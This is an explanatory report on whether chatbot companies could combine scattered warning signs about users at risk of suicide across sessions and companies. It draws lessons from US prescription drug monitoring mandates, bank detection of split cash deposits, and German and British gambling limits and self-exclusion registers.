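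Sharing records does less when scattered prescribing isn't the main problem. In *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events*, Constantin, Waljee and colleagues (2025) used nearly 600,000 operations on Medicare patients aged 65 or over to compare 21 states that introduced mandates in 2017 or 2018 with ten that had none. The mandates did not change how often patients went home with opioids, or how many overdosed, returned to hospital or died within 30 days. Surgeons may see little risk of doctor shopping in a patient who has just had a hip replaced. In the five states with the strictest mandates, however, the share of opioid prescriptions lasting more than a week fell by three percentage points.

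Results in Victoria were similarly disappointing. Australian Pharmacist reports that a 2023 study found no significant effect on high-dose opioid prescribing or risky drug combinations, which are two of the three triggers for a red notification in SafeScript, the state's monitoring system. Instead, doctors wrote fewer low-dose prescriptions and started more patients on medicines that the system did not monitor.

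The benefits can also reach people other than the patient. *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking* (Dave, Erten and colleagues, 2025) found that women's reports to police of intimate partner violence fell by about 9% after states introduced mandates, though the effect took about four years to appear. Voluntary programs again had no effect.

### Whether fewer people died

A fall in multiple prescriber episodes matters mainly if it leads to fewer overdoses, and the evidence for that is much weaker. In Buchmueller and Carey's study, opioid poisonings fell after mandates, but not by enough to rule out chance. In *Association Between Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Nonfatal and Fatal Drug Overdoses*, Fink, Schleimer and colleagues (2018) reviewed ten studies of overdose deaths after states introduced PDMPs. Three found a decrease, six found no change and one found an increase. The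 three that found a decrease all left out some states, while the six that found no change used data from every state. Fink and colleagues judged the evidence largely insufficient to conclude that PDMPs either raised or lowered overdoses.

*Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs and Prescription Opioid–Related Outcomes in the United States* (Puac-Polanco, Chihuri and colleagues, 2020) was a little more positive. Four of the eight studies of deaths it reviewed found a reduction, and programs with mandates appeared to do better than those without. However, the review excluded studies that dealt only with illegal opioids such as heroin. If a mandate prevented 20 deaths from prescription opioids while 30 more people died from heroin, the mandate could look like a success in this review.

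Later reviews have not settled what PDMPs achieve. *Prescription drug monitoring programs evaluation* (Tay, Makeham and colleagues, 2023) examined 12 earlier reviews, rated two thirds of them low quality or worse, and found that the reported effects varied widely. None of the 12 included an economic evaluation, so after decades of PDMPs it was still unclear whether they were worth their cost.

Joshi and colleagues compared overdose deaths in 1,340 US counties over a more recent and much deadlier period, 2013 to 2020, as the number of states with mandates rose from two to 36. Their model adjusted for other drug laws, local poverty and unemployment, and several other factors. It estimated a relative rate, which is the death rate under a mandate divided by the rate without one, so a value of 1.15 means a 15% higher death rate. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which show the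 uncertainty in each estimate.

| Population | All opioid deaths | Deaths involving opioids of the prescription type, such as oxycodone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.15 (1.11–1.20) | 0.98 (0.93–1.03) |
| White | 1.14 (1.10–1.19) | 0.96 (0.92–1.01) |
| Black | 1.23 (1.14–1.33) | 1.11 (1.00–1.24) |
| Hispanic | 1.32 (1.21–1.44) | 1.14 (1.01–1.29) |

Mandates are meant to prevent deaths from prescription opioids, but those deaths hardly changed overall. When the researchers included more counties, they found a reduction among White people. But deaths from all opioids combined were higher under mandates in every group, with the largest increase among Hispanic and Black people.

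### Displacement to heroin and fentanyl

Joshi and colleagues suggest displacement as an explanation. Someone dependent on oxycodone still needs it after a doctor sees a red notification and refuses to prescribe. If they can't get treatment for the dependence, they may buy heroin or fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid. A dealer's tablets, unlike a pharmacy's, may contain unknown drugs or doses, so a PDMP could work as designed and still leave the person in more danger.

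Several other findings fit this account. In Fink and colleagues' review, three of the six studies of heroin deaths found an increase after a state introduced a PDMP, although the other three found small decreases that could have been due to chance. Dave and colleagues cite research in which mandates reduced deaths from prescription opioids but increased deaths from heroin. In their own data, partner violence fell overall, but incidents in which police suspected the attacker of using heroin rose slightly. The patients in Buchmueller and Carey's study who turned to prescribers in other states show a milder kind of displacement, in which people stayed with legal drugs but got them where the database didn't record it.

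The increase in deaths may have other causes. Fentanyl spread across the United States during the same years, at different speeds in different places. If it arrived in a state at about the same time as a mandate, the mandate would appear to have increased deaths even if it had no effect. States may also have passed mandates because deaths were already rising. Joshi and colleagues say that they cannot make causal claims and that they couldn't measure the local supply of illegal drugs.

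In the same model, laws that made naloxone easier to get were linked to 16% more opioid deaths, almost the same increase as for PDMP mandates. Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, so it is hard to believe that easier access caused that many extra deaths. More likely, states passed naloxone laws as the crisis worsened, and the same bias could account for some or all of the increase linked to mandates.

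Displacement also doesn't fully explain the differences between racial groups. If Black and Hispanic patients had simply moved from oxycodone to fentanyl, fewer of them should have died from overdoses involving oxycodone and similar drugs, but these deaths rose. Some may also have involved fentanyl, since a death certificate can list several drugs. Joshi and colleagues suggest that doctors may have cut off Black and Hispanic patients more readily, and that these patients then had less access to addiction treatment. They cite an earlier study in which mandates reduced opioid dispensing more for Black patients than for White ones. They could not test this explanation because their data had no individual treatment histories.

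Studies of prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) disagree partly because they cover different periods and define mandates to use a PDMP differently. In the early 2010s, most opioid deaths involved prescription drugs, which a PDMP can influence. By 2020, most involved synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, and pharmacy records don't include dealers' sales. Dave and colleagues counted 19 states with mandates by 2019, whereas Constantin and colleagues counted 40 that had introduced one for at least some circumstances between 2014 and 2019.

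According to Dave and colleagues, doctors can take three or four years to make full use of a PDMP after a mandate, and patients may have stockpiled pills in the meantime. A study that ends soon after a mandate could therefore miss most of the benefit, as well as any harm that builds up slowly.

The evidence shows that mandates reduce the number of patients who get opioids from many prescribers, but it is not strong enough to conclude that they save lives. There is good evidence that displacement happens to some people, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

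### What happens to patients who are refused

A red notification shows that a pattern exists, and the clinician decides how to respond. They might talk with the patient about pain, refer them for addiction treatment, or refuse to prescribe. Picco and colleagues report that clinicians have little guidance on caring for patients with multiple prescribers, and that little is known about whether clinicians can tell misuse from complex medical needs. Earlier research links the use of PDMPs to stigma, sudden withdrawal of medicines and the dismissal of patients from practices. In studies of patients whose opioids were stopped abruptly, some moved to illegal drugs, went to hospital, overdosed or died.

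*Opioid deprescribing* (Langford and Chiu, 2025) compares deprescribing with policies that apply one opioid limit to a whole population. In deprescribing, the doctor and patient agree on a plan to reduce opioids that takes account of the patient's pain, risks and wishes. Deprescribing generally seems to lower opioid use without making pain worse. Population-wide limits have had worse results for some patients, including untreated pain, mental health crises and suicide. After US authorities published prescribing guidelines in 2016, for example, some doctors and institutions treated the suggested doses as hard limits and cut patients off.

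Langford and Chiu discuss harms from many kinds of opioid policy, not only PDMPs. They also cite evidence that PDMPs can improve communication between clinicians and patients and reduce harmful events. But patients who take opioids often face suspicion. Some have to sign treatment contracts or give urine samples, which doctors rarely ask of people with other chronic illnesses, and many feel that others see them only as an "addict". People who expect to be treated this way have a reason to hide their symptoms or avoid care.

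Nobody seems to know how often a PDMP alert ends in a refusal or what usually happens next. Researchers could find out by following patients after their first red notification and comparing those whose doctors kept treating them with those whose doctors did not. The comparison would have to account for doctors probably refusing the patients who worry them most.

### What carries over to chatbots

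The most direct lesson for a chatbot company is that joined records help only if someone uses them. Doctors in Florida rarely logged in to the state's database, and Liefvoort's doctors did not check theirs, although the law required it. OpenAI's safety summaries resemble the Victorian pop-up because they give ChatGPT the information while it is generating a reply. A risk history that reviewers had to remember to open would be more like Florida's database.

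The one-clinic result suggests that a company should find out how people ordinarily split their use across chats before it sets a threshold. Opening four chats in a week probably means as little as seeing four doctors at a busy practice. A rule that counted chats would mostly flag people who like to start new ones. New South Wales counted only the kind of spread that seemed unusual. A chatbot company could likewise ignore the number of sessions and look at what people disclosed in them.

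Prescription monitoring also shows how a measure of success can mislead. If a company refused to talk to users with several flags, its count of worrying conversations would fall, just as multiple prescriber episodes did. Some of those users might have found help, and others might have moved to a companion app with no safeguards. The company's records would look the same in both cases unless it also tracked how people were doing after they left.

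Displacement may be less of a problem for chatbots if they respond to an alert with help rather than refusal. A PDMP often blocks a dependent patient's access to a drug, which gives the patient a strong reason to look elsewhere. A chatbot that detects that a user is having a bad month and responds with more care takes nothing away from them. Banning an account or ending a conversation is much closer to refusing a prescription, and the evidence from patients whose medicines were stopped abruptly is a reason to be wary of doing either without offering an alternative.

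The mechanism transfers much less well to chatbot conversations. A prescription is a countable event with a date, a drug, a dose and a prescriber, and two pharmacies will agree on whether it happened. Teresa's remark that her brother would be better off without her has no measure comparable to a dose. A company can count flags instead, but each flag is only a classifier's guess. When SafeScript shows that a patient has four prescribers, that count is seldom wrong, though the conclusion drawn from it may be.

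The law also requires pharmacies to send their records to PDMPs, and each record names a patient whom a doctor has usually met. Many chatbot accounts have little more than an email address, and no similar law makes every chatbot company report worrying conversations to a shared database. A company could make accounts much easier to link by asking users to prove who they are, but Teresa might then keep using its chatbot for her CV and turn to an app that doesn't ask for proof on her worst nights.

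## What has the detection of split cash transactions achieved?

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 allowed the US Treasury to make banks report large cash transactions, and in 1972 the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. Anyone who knew the rule could avoid a report by depositing $9,000 at a time, so banks and the government have spent decades looking for people who split their cash. A chatbot company that combines signals across sessions would have much the same task.

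### Two kinds of report

Banks, casinos and other financial businesses must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a person's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The form has 57 fields, including the name, address and taxpayer number of the person who handed over the cash. Filing is automatic and does not mean that the business suspects anything. For example, a bank will usually file a CTR when a café deposits $12,000 in cash after a busy holiday weekend.

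In 1987 the Treasury added an aggregation rule aimed at people who split their cash transactions to avoid these reports. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that either the cash paid in or the cash taken out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must count transactions across its branches and cash machines. Because the person who brings the cash may not own the account, the bank must also total the transactions separately for the person who makes them and the person who benefits.

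A suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on the bank's judgement. A bank must file one if transactions add up to at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect, for example, that the customer designed them to avoid a CTR. Both kinds of report go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury.

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued with the main banking regulators, gives the legal definition of structuring. A person commits structuring by making or attempting one or more cash transactions, in any amount, to evade the CTR rules. The transactions can take place at one bank or several, on one day or many. A single deposit of $9,500 can therefore be structuring, and twenty such deposits may be legal, depending on the customer's purpose, which doesn't appear in the bank's records.

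### One sum of $27,000

Suppose a man has $27,000 in cash and deposits it in three parts of $9,000.

| How the cash arrives | Highest daily total at any one bank | CTR required? | What might lead to a SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three deposits at one bank on one day | $27,000 | Yes, if the bank knows they are his | Signs that he was trying to avoid the report |
| One deposit a day at one bank, for three days | $9,000 | No | The pattern, together with other signs of his purpose |
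| One deposit at each of three banks | $9,000 | No | Something odd about a single deposit, such as a question about the reporting limit |

Even the first case depends on linking the payments to the man. If his sister pays one of the parts into his account at another branch, the bank should still add it to the total. If she pays it into her own account on his behalf, the bank probably won't know that the money is his.

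A bank can also fail to record who brought the cash. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls. According to the Justice Department, one man moved more than $470 million through the bank while giving its staff gift cards, and the bank left his name off hundreds of the CTRs for his transactions. Investigators searching for his name would not have found those reports.

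To add up small transactions, a bank must keep details of transactions that turn out not to matter, because it can't know in the morning whether a customer's $4,000 is the first part of $12,000. Banks told GAO that they start recording who brought in the cash at very different amounts. One large bank starts at $500, some banks record it for every transaction, and three large banks don't record it below $10,000. A chatbot company has a similar choice about how much to keep from mild conversations, because it can't combine them later if it has kept nothing.

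The three-bank case is the hardest, and the government's national database does not solve it. None of the banks has a transaction large enough for a CTR, and none has much reason to file a SAR, so FinCEN has no reports to link. A shared register of serious chatbot flags would have the same gap. If Teresa's conversations at each company were too mild to flag, the register would have no entry for her.

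### How banks look for patterns

Banks' monitoring software often starts with rules that cover a period of time. A simple rule might raise an alert when cash deposits below $10,000 add up to more than $10,000 within five days. It would catch the man who makes three deposits on three days, but every week it would also flag a café that deposits $3,000 in cash a day.

The bank could narrow the rule to deposits between $8,000 and $10,000. This would spare the café, but the man could avoid the rule by making four deposits of $6,750. Lengthening the period would catch people who split their cash more slowly, but also more people who are just depositing wages or savings. Comparing customers' deposits with their own past deposits would help spare the café, whose deposits hardly change, but would not help catch someone who has been splitting cash since the account opened.

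Banks can also combine accounts that share an address, a phone number or a signatory. Relatives and business partners share these details too, so banks can mistake different people's accounts for one person's, as can happen when linking chatbot accounts.

Graph methods go beyond shared details and trace how money moves between accounts. The software treats each account as a point and each payment as a line between two points. Suppose six people each deposit $4,500 in cash and transfer it to a seventh account within the week. Each deposit is unremarkable on its own, but together they form a recognisable pattern of small cash sums converging on one account.

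A program can search for such shapes directly or learn them from past cases. In a graph neural network, each account starts with a list of numbers describing its activity. The network combines each account's list with the lists of the accounts it has dealt with, then repeats this step a few times, so an account's final score also reflects its neighbours and their neighbours. A landlord who collects rent from six tenants produces nearly the same shape as the six depositors, so the amounts, timing and use of cash still matter.

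This method works only when payments connect the accounts. Teresa's work and personal accounts never send each other anything, so a chatbot company would have to rely on shared details such as a laptop or phone number, which are uncertain evidence of a link.

Most alerts at banks don't lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Banks sometimes combine several alerts in one SAR, so the share of alerts that contributed to a report was probably higher than 4%. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement.

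The institute has an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome, and investigators can use a SAR without contacting the bank that filed it. But counting a SAR as a success is generous, because it records an unconfirmed suspicion.

Even a correct finding of structuring may not reveal a more serious crime. In 2017 the inspector general for the IRS, the US tax authority, examined a sample of cases in which the IRS had seized money for structuring. In about nine in ten, the money appeared to have come from a legal source. Some owners ran small cash businesses and had kept their deposits low for reasons such as sparing the bank paperwork. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or had been split to hide another crime.

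As with suicide risk, a bank's precision depends on what counts as a true case. It could be high if everyone who split cash to avoid a report counts, but very low if only people laundering criminal money do.

### What investigators do with the reports

Financial institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. According to GAO, law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's main portal during that time. Some agencies also download the reports to their own systems. Counting both sources, GAO found that in 2023 agencies accessed less than 3% of the reports filed over the ten years.

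These figures only roughly measure how much investigators use the reports. An investigator can download up to 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or read a report's main details on a results page without opening it. One agency's system counts a report as accessed whenever it appears on a page that combines several sources.

GAO also surveyed the 327 agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60% replied. It estimated from their answers that 96% of agencies had used CTRs between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. About 47% searched them as a standard step in every case.

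The low access rate is consistent with the high ratings. Investigators mostly use CTRs to look up people they already suspect, and 91% of agencies at least occasionally found leads for existing investigations this way. Keeping all the reports can be useful even if investigators never open most of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will need. For instance, officials told GAO that a CTR may identify the person who carried a company's cash to the bank when the bank's own records do not.

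A chatbot company would be more interested in using combined signals to find new suspects, but the evidence that CTRs help with this is weaker. About two thirds of agencies had at least occasionally used CTRs to identify the need for a new investigation, but many officials said this was not typical and that a SAR was a more common starting point. The criminal investigation branch of the IRS opened an average of about 35 cases a year from CTRs between 2020 and 2022. Institutions were filing about 18 million CTRs a year around then, which works out to roughly one case for every 500,000 reports. Other agencies may also have opened cases from CTRs, but few track how many.

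An estimated 90% of agencies could have used SARs in place of CTRs, and 64% thought they could have done so with similar efficiency.

Counting how often investigators use CTRs arguably understates their value. Officials from many agencies said that the threshold forces criminals to change their behaviour in ways that banks can detect. Financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring on SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, and agencies accessed structuring SARs through the portal more than 450,000 times a year for most of that period. Without the CTR, people would have no reason to split their cash, and this evidence would not exist. It is hard to tell how much crime the evidence exposes, because the recorded instances include cases involving people like the small business owners whose money the IRS seized.

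### When larger totals look more useful

Combining transactions can make a currency transaction report harder to use. One large bank described reports that each listed more than 750 people or businesses involved in the transactions. Officials from two agencies said that large combined reports may group unrelated transactions, making the money difficult to trace.

Yet investigators accessed these reports the most. In fiscal year 2023, agencies accessed 52.4% of the CTRs with more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of those with one to five. GAO warns that the large reports may simply match more searches because they contain more names.

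A rough calculation supports this explanation. If each name on a report independently has a 1% chance of matching an investigator's search during a year, a report with two names has about a 2% chance of at least one match, and a report with 75 names has a 53% chance (1 − 0.99⁷⁵). These are close to the real figures, although the calculation assumes that a name on a long report is no more useful than a name on a short one.

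The same could happen with chatbot records. If reviewers searched users' histories for signs of distress, they would open the longest histories most often. A company that measured usefulness by how often reviewers opened a record might then conclude that it should store more.

### Missing results

After five decades of CTRs, nobody knows how many convictions they have led to or how much crime they have prevented. Only about 13% of the agencies in the survey tracked their own use of the reports. Of the 23 that described their tracking, two recorded anything about outcomes. Officials from four agencies said they don't mention CTRs in court records or warrants, so outside researchers could not easily reconstruct the results.

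The wider effort against money laundering has the same gap. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that individual agencies recorded convictions and forfeitures, but no complete government-wide figures existed. FinCEN's surveys of law enforcement had response rates of only 2% to 10%, so the replies could be badly unrepresentative. A Justice Department task force had begun building a shared database of results, but the department closed the task force in 2025.

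The evidence on prescription monitoring is much better than the evidence on detecting split cash transactions, even though the studies disagree about deaths. States introduced their prescription monitoring mandates at different times, so researchers could compare them, and death certificates recorded an important outcome. The CTR threshold has applied nationwide since 1972, so researchers can't compare states in the same way, and successful money laundering goes unrecorded. A chatbot company could avoid some of these problems by introducing joined records for a randomly chosen group of users first and deciding beforehand which outcomes to measure.

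### A threshold from 1972

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. If it had, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs in every year since 2014. The threshold once picked out unusually large sums, but it now covers the routine takings of supermarkets and petrol stations, whose CTRs investigators access less often than average.

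A chatbot company could have a similar problem if it kept a classifier's threshold fixed while users began to discuss their feelings more openly. The number of flags would rise even though the number of people in danger had not changed.

GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, for example by raising the threshold or exempting more businesses, and simplify the rules for adding up transactions. FinCEN agreed with these and two other recommendations, but GAO still lists all four as open.

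Congress has considered doing it by law. A House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and the main SAR thresholds from $5,000 to $10,000 and from $2,000 to $3,000, and would adjust them for inflation every five years. It came out of committee in early 2026 but has not become law. ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill with the same increases. Under either bill, the man with $27,000 could deposit it all at once without a CTR, so he would no longer have a reason to split it.

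FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July 2026 that officials might raise the CTR threshold, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). By September the Treasury was considering thresholds that would depend partly on how long a bank had known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). This idea makes some statistical sense, since a large deposit from a shop that has used the same bank for 20 years is probably weaker evidence of crime than one from a new customer. NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries* lists the two bodies' actions into the autumn of 2026 and includes no change to the thresholds.

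Near the Mexican border, the government has instead lowered the reporting threshold. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, in certain areas to report cash transactions above $200. It raised the floor to $1,000 that September, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025). A year later, it was requiring some businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, as Blankenship (2026) describes in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*. Three cash transactions of $9,000 at one of these businesses would each produce a report. A lower threshold makes splitting much harder, but only by requiring reports on almost everyone who uses a substantial amount of cash.

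### Being close to the threshold

A customer who deposits $9,800 may be trying to avoid a report or may simply have that amount to deposit. Banks had reason to report such customers anyway, because a regulator could later criticise them for missing a case of structuring. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance that transactions at or near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a SAR. A bank must file one only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed the transactions to evade the reporting rules.

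The guidance does not change the law, and banks may still set their software to look for deposits just below the threshold. It treats the alert and the report as separate steps. An alert can start a review in which the bank looks for evidence of purpose, such as a customer taking back part of a deposit on learning about the CTR.

The guidance also shows how cautious banks had become. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks file a new SAR at least every 90 days if suspicious activity continued. Over time, banks came to treat this suggestion as an obligation to review every reported customer again. FinCEN had also encouraged banks to document their decisions not to file. The 2025 guidance states that neither the repeat reviews nor the documentation is compulsory.

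### Over-reporting and closed accounts

Banks have good reason to file too many reports. A regulator can fine a bank for a SAR that it should have filed, while a needless SAR costs the bank only the time it takes to write. A bank that wants to keep its expected costs down will report a customer whenever

p × F > c

where p is the chance that the customer is laundering money, F is what the bank expects to pay if it misses a real case, and c is the cost of filing. If F is $1 million and c is $100, the bank should report anyone with a chance above 0.01%. If the government raises F to $10 million, the bank should report anyone above 0.001%. These amounts are invented, but the direction is clear. Larger penalties for missed cases lead to more reports on people who have done nothing wrong.

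The economist Előd Takáts analysed this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, the bank knows more about its customers than the government does, and its reports are useful because they show which of them are most suspicious. If fines for missed cases are too high, the bank protects itself by reporting everyone, and the government can no longer tell from the reports who is most suspicious. Real banks have not gone that far, since they still dismiss most alerts. But financial institutions filed about 4.6 million SARs in fiscal year 2023, so investigators have many reports to sort through.

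A bank can also protect itself by closing the account. A small business that keeps triggering alerts may cost more to monitor than it brings in. GAO estimated in a 2018 report that about 80% of banks in the region along the Mexican border had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. Some of those customers were presumably criminals, but the rest lost their accounts because of a rough judgement about risk that the bank had no duty to confirm.

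Closing an account also stops the bank from monitoring the customer, who may start again at another bank that has no record of the earlier alerts. OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account similarly split her record between accounts.

Customers often don't learn the reason. Federal law forbids banks from revealing that they have filed a SAR, and some banks were unsure how much else they could say. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) clarifies that a bank may discuss the transactions that worried it, ask the customer about them, and explain that it is restricting or closing an account because of suspected fraud. A bank can therefore ask the café owner why her deposits are always just under $10,000, and an honest answer may resolve the bank's concern.

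The government has also proposed penalising banks less for missed cases. In April, FinCEN (2026) published a draft rule that would judge banks' programmes by their effectiveness and let banks move resources from lower risks to higher ones. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained in FinCEN's announcement that Washington had measured success by "the volume of paperwork". According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, the proposal accepts that no institution can detect every illicit transaction and would make it harder to take action against a bank for lapses in carrying out a sound programme.

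This should reduce defensive reporting, though it may also lead some banks to look less carefully. The TD Bank case shows that criminals can profit greatly from weak monitoring. Without better data on outcomes, the government will struggle to tell whether a fall in SARs means fewer useless reports or more missed crimes.

### Joint analysis across banks

If no single bank can see the whole $27,000, banks could analyse their transactions together. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, tested this in Project Aurora and published the results in 2023. The project team created synthetic payment data with money-laundering schemes hidden in it. They compared monitoring at individual banks with joint monitoring within a country and across borders, using machine learning, graph methods and techniques that protect customers' data.

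Joint analysis detected up to three times as many complex schemes as the rule-based monitoring that banks now do separately, with up to 80% fewer false positives. This is encouraging, since a wider view usually increases either the cases found or the false alarms. But part of the improvement came from replacing simple rules with better methods, so pooling the data may account for less of it than these figures suggest. The figures are also the best results, and they come from synthetic data, where the hidden schemes follow patterns that the designers thought of.

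In 2020, five Dutch banks founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL), which combined pseudonymised payments by their business customers and looked for patterns that no single bank could see. The Dutch government then proposed a law to support this joint monitoring on a larger scale. In 2022, the country's data protection authority objected that the plan would put payments above €100 into a central system and amount to mass surveillance by banks.

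The banks began to wind TMNL down in 2024, after the European Union agreed new money-laundering rules that left too little room for pooling payment data on that scale. The project ran into trouble because finding weak signals spread over several banks meant examining the payments of businesses that no bank suspected, which was the part lawmakers were least willing to allow.

Singapore chose a narrower design. In April 2024, its central bank and six large banks launched COSMIC, a platform for sharing information about customers. A bank can use it to ask another bank about a customer, answer such a request, or warn the others. COSMIC covers only business customers and began with three risks, including the misuse of shell companies. Banks may share information only when a customer shows a specified set of warning signs.

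That condition protects ordinary customers much better than TMNL's approach did, but it brings back part of the original problem, because one bank must see enough to be suspicious before any of them can share information. COSMIC could help the second and third banks once the first has noticed something, but it would do little to detect a customer who looked unremarkable at all three.

Chatbot companies setting up a shared system would face the same choice. If they exchanged information only about users with a serious flag, they could warn one another about someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whom OpenAI had already banned. But to find Teresa, they would have to compare the mild conversations of people who had not worried any of them.

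### Splitting cash and opening a new chat

Splitting cash to avoid a CTR is an offence, even if the money is honestly earned, so a bank may reasonably treat the splitting itself as evidence. A chatbot company would learn very little from Teresa's use of three chats instead of one, because opening a new chat breaks no rule and people who do it usually aren't trying to avoid anything.

Deposits just below $10,000 can suggest evasion because the reporting limit is public and some customers deliberately stay under it. Chatbot companies don't publish the scores at which their classifiers flag messages, so a message that scores just under the threshold is only moderately worrying and isn't evidence that its writer was trying to avoid a flag. This could change if people learned which phrases bring up a helpline banner and began to avoid them, but many would do so out of embarrassment or fear of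 being sent to hospital.

The secrecy of SARs also makes sense only for suspects. A launderer who learns of a report may move the money, so the bank has to keep the report secret. A person in distress is more likely to benefit from an alert if someone talks to them about it, and they can then correct it if it is wrong.

The incentive to over-report applies much more directly to chatbot companies. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they believe it could have prevented, while a user it reported needlessly would find it harder to show a comparable loss. Suppose a company expected to pay $1 million for each at-risk person it missed and $100 for each referral to outside help. By the formula above, it would refer anyone whose risk was above 0.01%. The average risk in the earlier example of a million users was 0.1%, so the company would save money by referring everyone without looking at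 any conversations.

No company would do that, because users would leave and the police would stop responding. But the calculation suggests that lawsuits will push companies to lower the threshold if courts and regulators count only the missed cases. Courts and regulators could offset some of this pressure by also asking companies how many referrals sent police or relatives to people who were in no danger.

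## Could chatbot companies warn one another about a person at risk?

By early December 2026, no chatbot company had announced a scheme for warning other companies about a user at risk. If Teresa has an alarming conversation with her companion app on Thursday night, OpenAI has no way to learn of it before she opens ChatGPT on Friday morning.

Companies do compare methods. In March 2026, the nonprofit Partnership on AI held a two-day workshop at OpenAI's office, where Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI joined mental health organisations and people who had lived with suicidal thoughts to work on good practice. Crisis Text Line (2026), a free text-message support service, announced in August that it would help the Youth AI Safety Institute develop standards for AI products on self-harm and suicide. Such standards could help Teresa if they lead the maker of her companion app to improve it, but neither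 company would learn anything about her from them.

Gambling regulators and social media companies have gone further, and their schemes show what companies can share with one another and what tends to go wrong.

### A deposit limit that covers every site

A gambler who deposits €900 a month at each of five websites may look like an ordinary customer to each one. Germany addresses this with a central system called LUGAS, which applies a single deposit limit, normally €1,000 a month, across all licensed sites. The *Glücksspielstaatsvertrag 2021* (2020), a treaty between Germany's 16 states, sets these rules.

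Buchholz (2022) explains that when a customer tries to deposit money, the site reports the attempt to a central "limit file" before completing the deposit. Suppose a man has already deposited €600 at one site in May and tries to deposit €500 at another. His total would be €1,100, which is over the limit, so the second site has to refuse the deposit. A separate "activity file" prevents him from playing at two sites at once, and he must wait five minutes after leaving one before starting at another.

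LUGAS adds up amounts that are unremarkable individually, and any search for scattered warning signs would have to do the same. Nobody has to judge whether a customer has a gambling problem, because €600 is the same amount at every site. Chatbot companies have no common unit, so a message that scores 0.6 on one company's classifier might score 0.3 on another's. German gambling sites also have to verify each customer's identity, which makes it much easier to link a person's accounts.

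SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (2026) reports that the system processed data from more than 60 operators and about five million registered players in 2025. Although sports betting companies were legally required to join, they objected on data protection grounds and connected only in the second half of 2022, at least a year after the files opened.

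It is unclear how much harm the limit has prevented. The expert council that advises the German states has cited research in which people with gambling disorders spent far less than €1,000 a month on average, so many of them may never reach the limit. Those who do can move to an unlicensed site, which does not report to LUGAS.

Estimates of this displacement vary widely. Blockchain Research Lab's *Assessing the Black Market for Online Gambling in Germany* (2026) describes a survey of gamblers that the German regulator funded. Unlicensed sites received about 20% of the mentions in that survey and accounted for 23% of losses, according to University of Hohenheim's *Newsletter April 2026* (2026), though the sample was not representative. SBC News reports that several organisations estimate the unlicensed share of online gambling at more than half. The industry wants looser rules, so it has a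 reason to prefer the higher estimates, while the regulator has a reason to prefer the lower ones.

Neither estimate shows how many people left because of the deposit limit. Until July 2026, German sites also had to cap slot machine stakes at €1, which may have driven away just as many customers. The regulator has acknowledged structural weaknesses in the treaty that affect how many players stay with licensed sites, according to SBC News (2026), but it does not accept that these weaknesses justify reopening the restrictions.

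### A register that people join themselves

In Britain, people can block themselves from every licensed gambling website by registering with GAMSTOP. They choose a period, such as six months or five years, and can't end it early. GAMSTOP collects their name, date of birth, address, email and phone number, and gambling companies check their customers against the register. Since 2020, online gambling companies have had to take part to keep their licences.

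The GAMSTOP register tells a company that someone has asked to be turned away, without giving a reason. More than half a million people have signed up. In a 2021 evaluation that GAMSTOP commissioned, about four in five users surveyed said they had stopped gambling or cut down. This is encouraging, but people who register have already decided to stop, and those who went back to gambling may have been less willing to answer the survey.

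A 2019 BBC investigation found that people could get round the block by changing the details they gave when opening an account. Unlicensed sites also advertise that they are "not on GAMSTOP", which is likely to appeal most to people who have tried to quit and are struggling.

Self-exclusion misses anyone who never asks for it. In 2020 Britain's Gambling Commission challenged the industry to build a "single customer view", a way for companies to recognise a customer at risk across several sites. After trials, the industry launched GamProtect, a voluntary system in which one company can tell the others about a customer who meets strict criteria for serious harm. The others then stop that person from gambling with them.

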